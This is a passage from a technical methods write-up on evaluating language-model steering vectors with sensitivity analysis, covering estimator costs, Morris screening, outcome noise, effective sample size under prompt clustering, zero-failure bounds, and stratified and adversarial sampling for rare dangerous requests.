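The test also needs random vectors of the same length as the steering vector as controls. One isn't enough, because a single random vector can have a sizeable average effect by luck. With 19 controls tested on the same prompts and settings, a steering vector that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest mean. On 200 prompts, this takes 3,800 extra steered runs.

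A stricter control is a difference-in-means vector computed after shuffling the training labels and then scaled to the same length. Unlike a random vector, it points in a direction along which real activations vary.

### Estimators and their cost

The usual way to estimate total indices starts with two tables of random settings, A and B. Each has N rows, and each row contains one value for every factor. For each factor, the experimenter makes a copy of A and replaces only that factor's column with the one from B. The Jansen estimator of factor i's total index is

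T_i = (1/2N) Σ (Y_A − Y_A,i)² / Var(Y),

where Y_A is the outcome for a row of A and Y_A,i is the outcome for the same row after redrawing factor i. The swap index above has the same form.

The earlier example Y = α(1 + 1.5x), with α uniform on [−1, 1], shows why the formula works. Redrawing x changes its value half the time, and each change moves Y by 3α. The average squared change is ½ × 9 × ⅓ = 1.5. Half of that is 0.75, and dividing by Y's variance of 1.083 gives 0.69, which matches the total index of x found earlier.

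Estimating only the total indices of k factors takes N(k + 1) runs, one for each of the N rows of A and one for each row's k altered copies. First-order indices also require running the rows of B, and *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) gives the total for both sets of indices as N(k + 2) runs. With N = 1,000 and the five factors in the table, both sets take 7,000 steered runs.

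Each different prompt also needs one unsteered run. Changing the strength or layer doesn't change the prompt, so the 7,000 rows contain at most 5,000 different prompts, and the crossed sample takes at most 12,000 runs in total. This is practical when each run produces a single answer token, but much less so when each run produces a long reply that another model must rate.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) compared eight estimators in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. The results of earlier comparisons depended on the test function, the number of factors and the number of runs, which is itself a problem of local validity. Puy and colleagues therefore varied all of these at random. Jansen's estimator was among the best both for ranking factors and for approximating the true indices. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based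 sensitivity analysis* that designs with two sample matrices work better than designs with more.

An accurate estimate may need a much larger N. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) analyses a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The indices converged only gradually as the sample grew from 128 to 65,536 points. Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible for large image models, where every pixel is a factor. A steering test has far fewer factors, because the whole question can count as one. Resampling the rows, while keeping each row of A together with its altered copies, gives a confidence interval that shows whether N was large enough.

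#### Screening with fewer runs

When each run takes a lot of compute, the Morris method can identify factors to leave out. It starts from r random settings and changes each of the k factors once from each start, which takes r(k + 1) runs. With 20 starts and five factors, that is 120 runs. *Morris Screening*, a documentation page for the Python package UQpy, gives 5 to 50 as the usual range for r.

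An elementary effect is the change in the outcome divided by the size of the step. For each factor, the method reports the average absolute effect, μ*, and the standard deviation of the effects, σ. If a factor's effects are 2, −2, 2 and −2, their average is 0, but μ* and σ are both 2. A large σ means that the factor's effect depends on its own starting value or on the other factors, but μ* and σ can't be used to separate the two.

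Screening can miss a factor that matters only occasionally. If changing the system prompt affects the result in 5% of cases, 20 random starts have a 36% chance of including none of them.

#### Noise in the outcome

The formulas assume that the same settings always give the same outcome. This is nearly true of logit differences but not of sampled text. Random variation between replies adds to every squared difference, so it raises every total index. If this variation accounts for 20% of the variance of Y, a factor with no influence will have an estimated total index of about 0.20.

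The experimenter can measure this noise by repeating some rows without changing anything. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly separates the variance of benchmark scores into parts for the test item, the change in wording and the repeated run. Its rewordings are nested within items, which means each question has its own set. This design cannot separate a template's general effect from its interaction with the question, so the test proposed here uses the same templates for every question.

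### Categories and dependent factors

Sobol' indices can be computed for inputs with no natural order, such as templates and system prompts, as long as the experimenter assigns a probability to each option. With ten equally likely templates, each redraw has a one-in-ten chance of producing the same template again. When that happens, the outcome can't change, so the experimenter can enter a difference of zero without rerunning the model. Morris screening also works for categories if the experimenter uses the change in outcome without dividing it by a step size, which would be meaningless here.

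The usual interpretation of Sobol' indices requires independent factors (Panin, 2019, *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*). If some questions make no sense in some templates, one option is to treat the whole prompt as a single factor, as described earlier. This reduces the number of steered runs to 5,000 for N = 1,000, but the experimenter can't then separate the topic's influence from the template's.

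The other option is to cross the factors only for questions that work in all ten templates. If these make up 60% of real requests, the template's index applies to that 60%, and the write-up should include the figure. An experimenter with enough resources can use both options.

Panin studies a method that needs less compute. It fits a simple approximation to a limited number of runs and calculates the indices from the approximation. The error in the indices depends on how well the approximation fits, and it shrinks fastest when the output changes smoothly and there are few factors. The effect of a steering vector may change smoothly with its strength, but there is no reason to expect it to change smoothly from one system prompt to the next.

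### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose an experimenter tests a vector on 500 independent inputs and it never backfires. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%. In a product with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 6,000 failures daily. Lowering the upper bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent inputs without a failure.

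Independence is a demanding condition. Suppose the experimenter generates 1,000 prompts from ten templates, 100 from each, and the effects on two prompts with the same template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average effect is then larger than for independent prompts by a factor of 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.2 = 20.8. The effective sample size is

1,000 / 20.8 ≈ 48.

If the effects have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their average is 0.29. A calculation that ignored the templates would give 0.06.

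More prompts from the same templates would hardly help.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The calculation treats the ten templates as a random sample of the templates users might write. If the claim covers only these ten, the differences between them no longer add sampling error, and the effective sample is much larger. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes the error caused by items, prompt variants and repeats, which shrinks as more of them are tested, from the error caused by choosing a single model or scoring method, which more testing with the same one does not reduce.

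Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If failures were as strongly correlated within templates as the effects are, 1,000 prompts without a failure would provide roughly as much evidence as 48 independent ones, and the failure rate could still be about 6%.

### Rare but important inputs

A random sample contains few rare inputs. If one request in 1,000 asks for help with something dangerous, a random sample of 500 requests has a 61% chance of including none of these.

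Variance-based indices can also overlook rare inputs that do appear in the sample. Suppose the effects on ordinary requests have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while rare requests make up 0.1% of the sample and have a mean effect of −5. The difference between the two groups adds only 0.001 × 0.999 × 6² ≈ 0.04 to the variance, or about 3.5% of the total. A factor that only distinguished the rare requests from the rest would look unimportant, even though the vector fails badly on the requests that matter most.

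Stratified sampling solves part of the problem. The experimenter divides the target distribution into groups, tests a fixed number of inputs from each, and weights each group's results by its real frequency. Suppose the vector fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 30% of dangerous ones, and about 0.1% of requests are dangerous. The overall failure rate is then 2.03%, which is less informative than the two separate rates.

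To sample inputs for a global test, the experimenter must know which groups of inputs matter and how common they are. The sample also needs enough inputs from each group. Zero failures among 100 dangerous requests is still consistent with a 3% failure rate on such requests.

Adversarial sampling searches for failures directly. One way is to rank inputs by the slope g(x)·v from the Taylor expansion. A single forward and backward pass for each request gives the slope of the logit difference at every layer, so an experimenter could rank 100,000 real requests and steer only the few hundred with the lowest slopes. Because the slope is local, this search would tend to miss inputs on which the effect is positive at low strengths and reverses at higher ones.

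One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a vector works on every input. But the failure rate among prompts chosen for their low slopes does not estimate the rate among users' prompts, unless the experimenter selects prompts at random with known probabilities and reweights the results. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate either, since a different search might have found some.

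When people will deliberately try to defeat a vector, measuring how much effort a capable attacker needs to find a failure is more useful than testing on last month's requests, which don't represent the inputs attackers will try.
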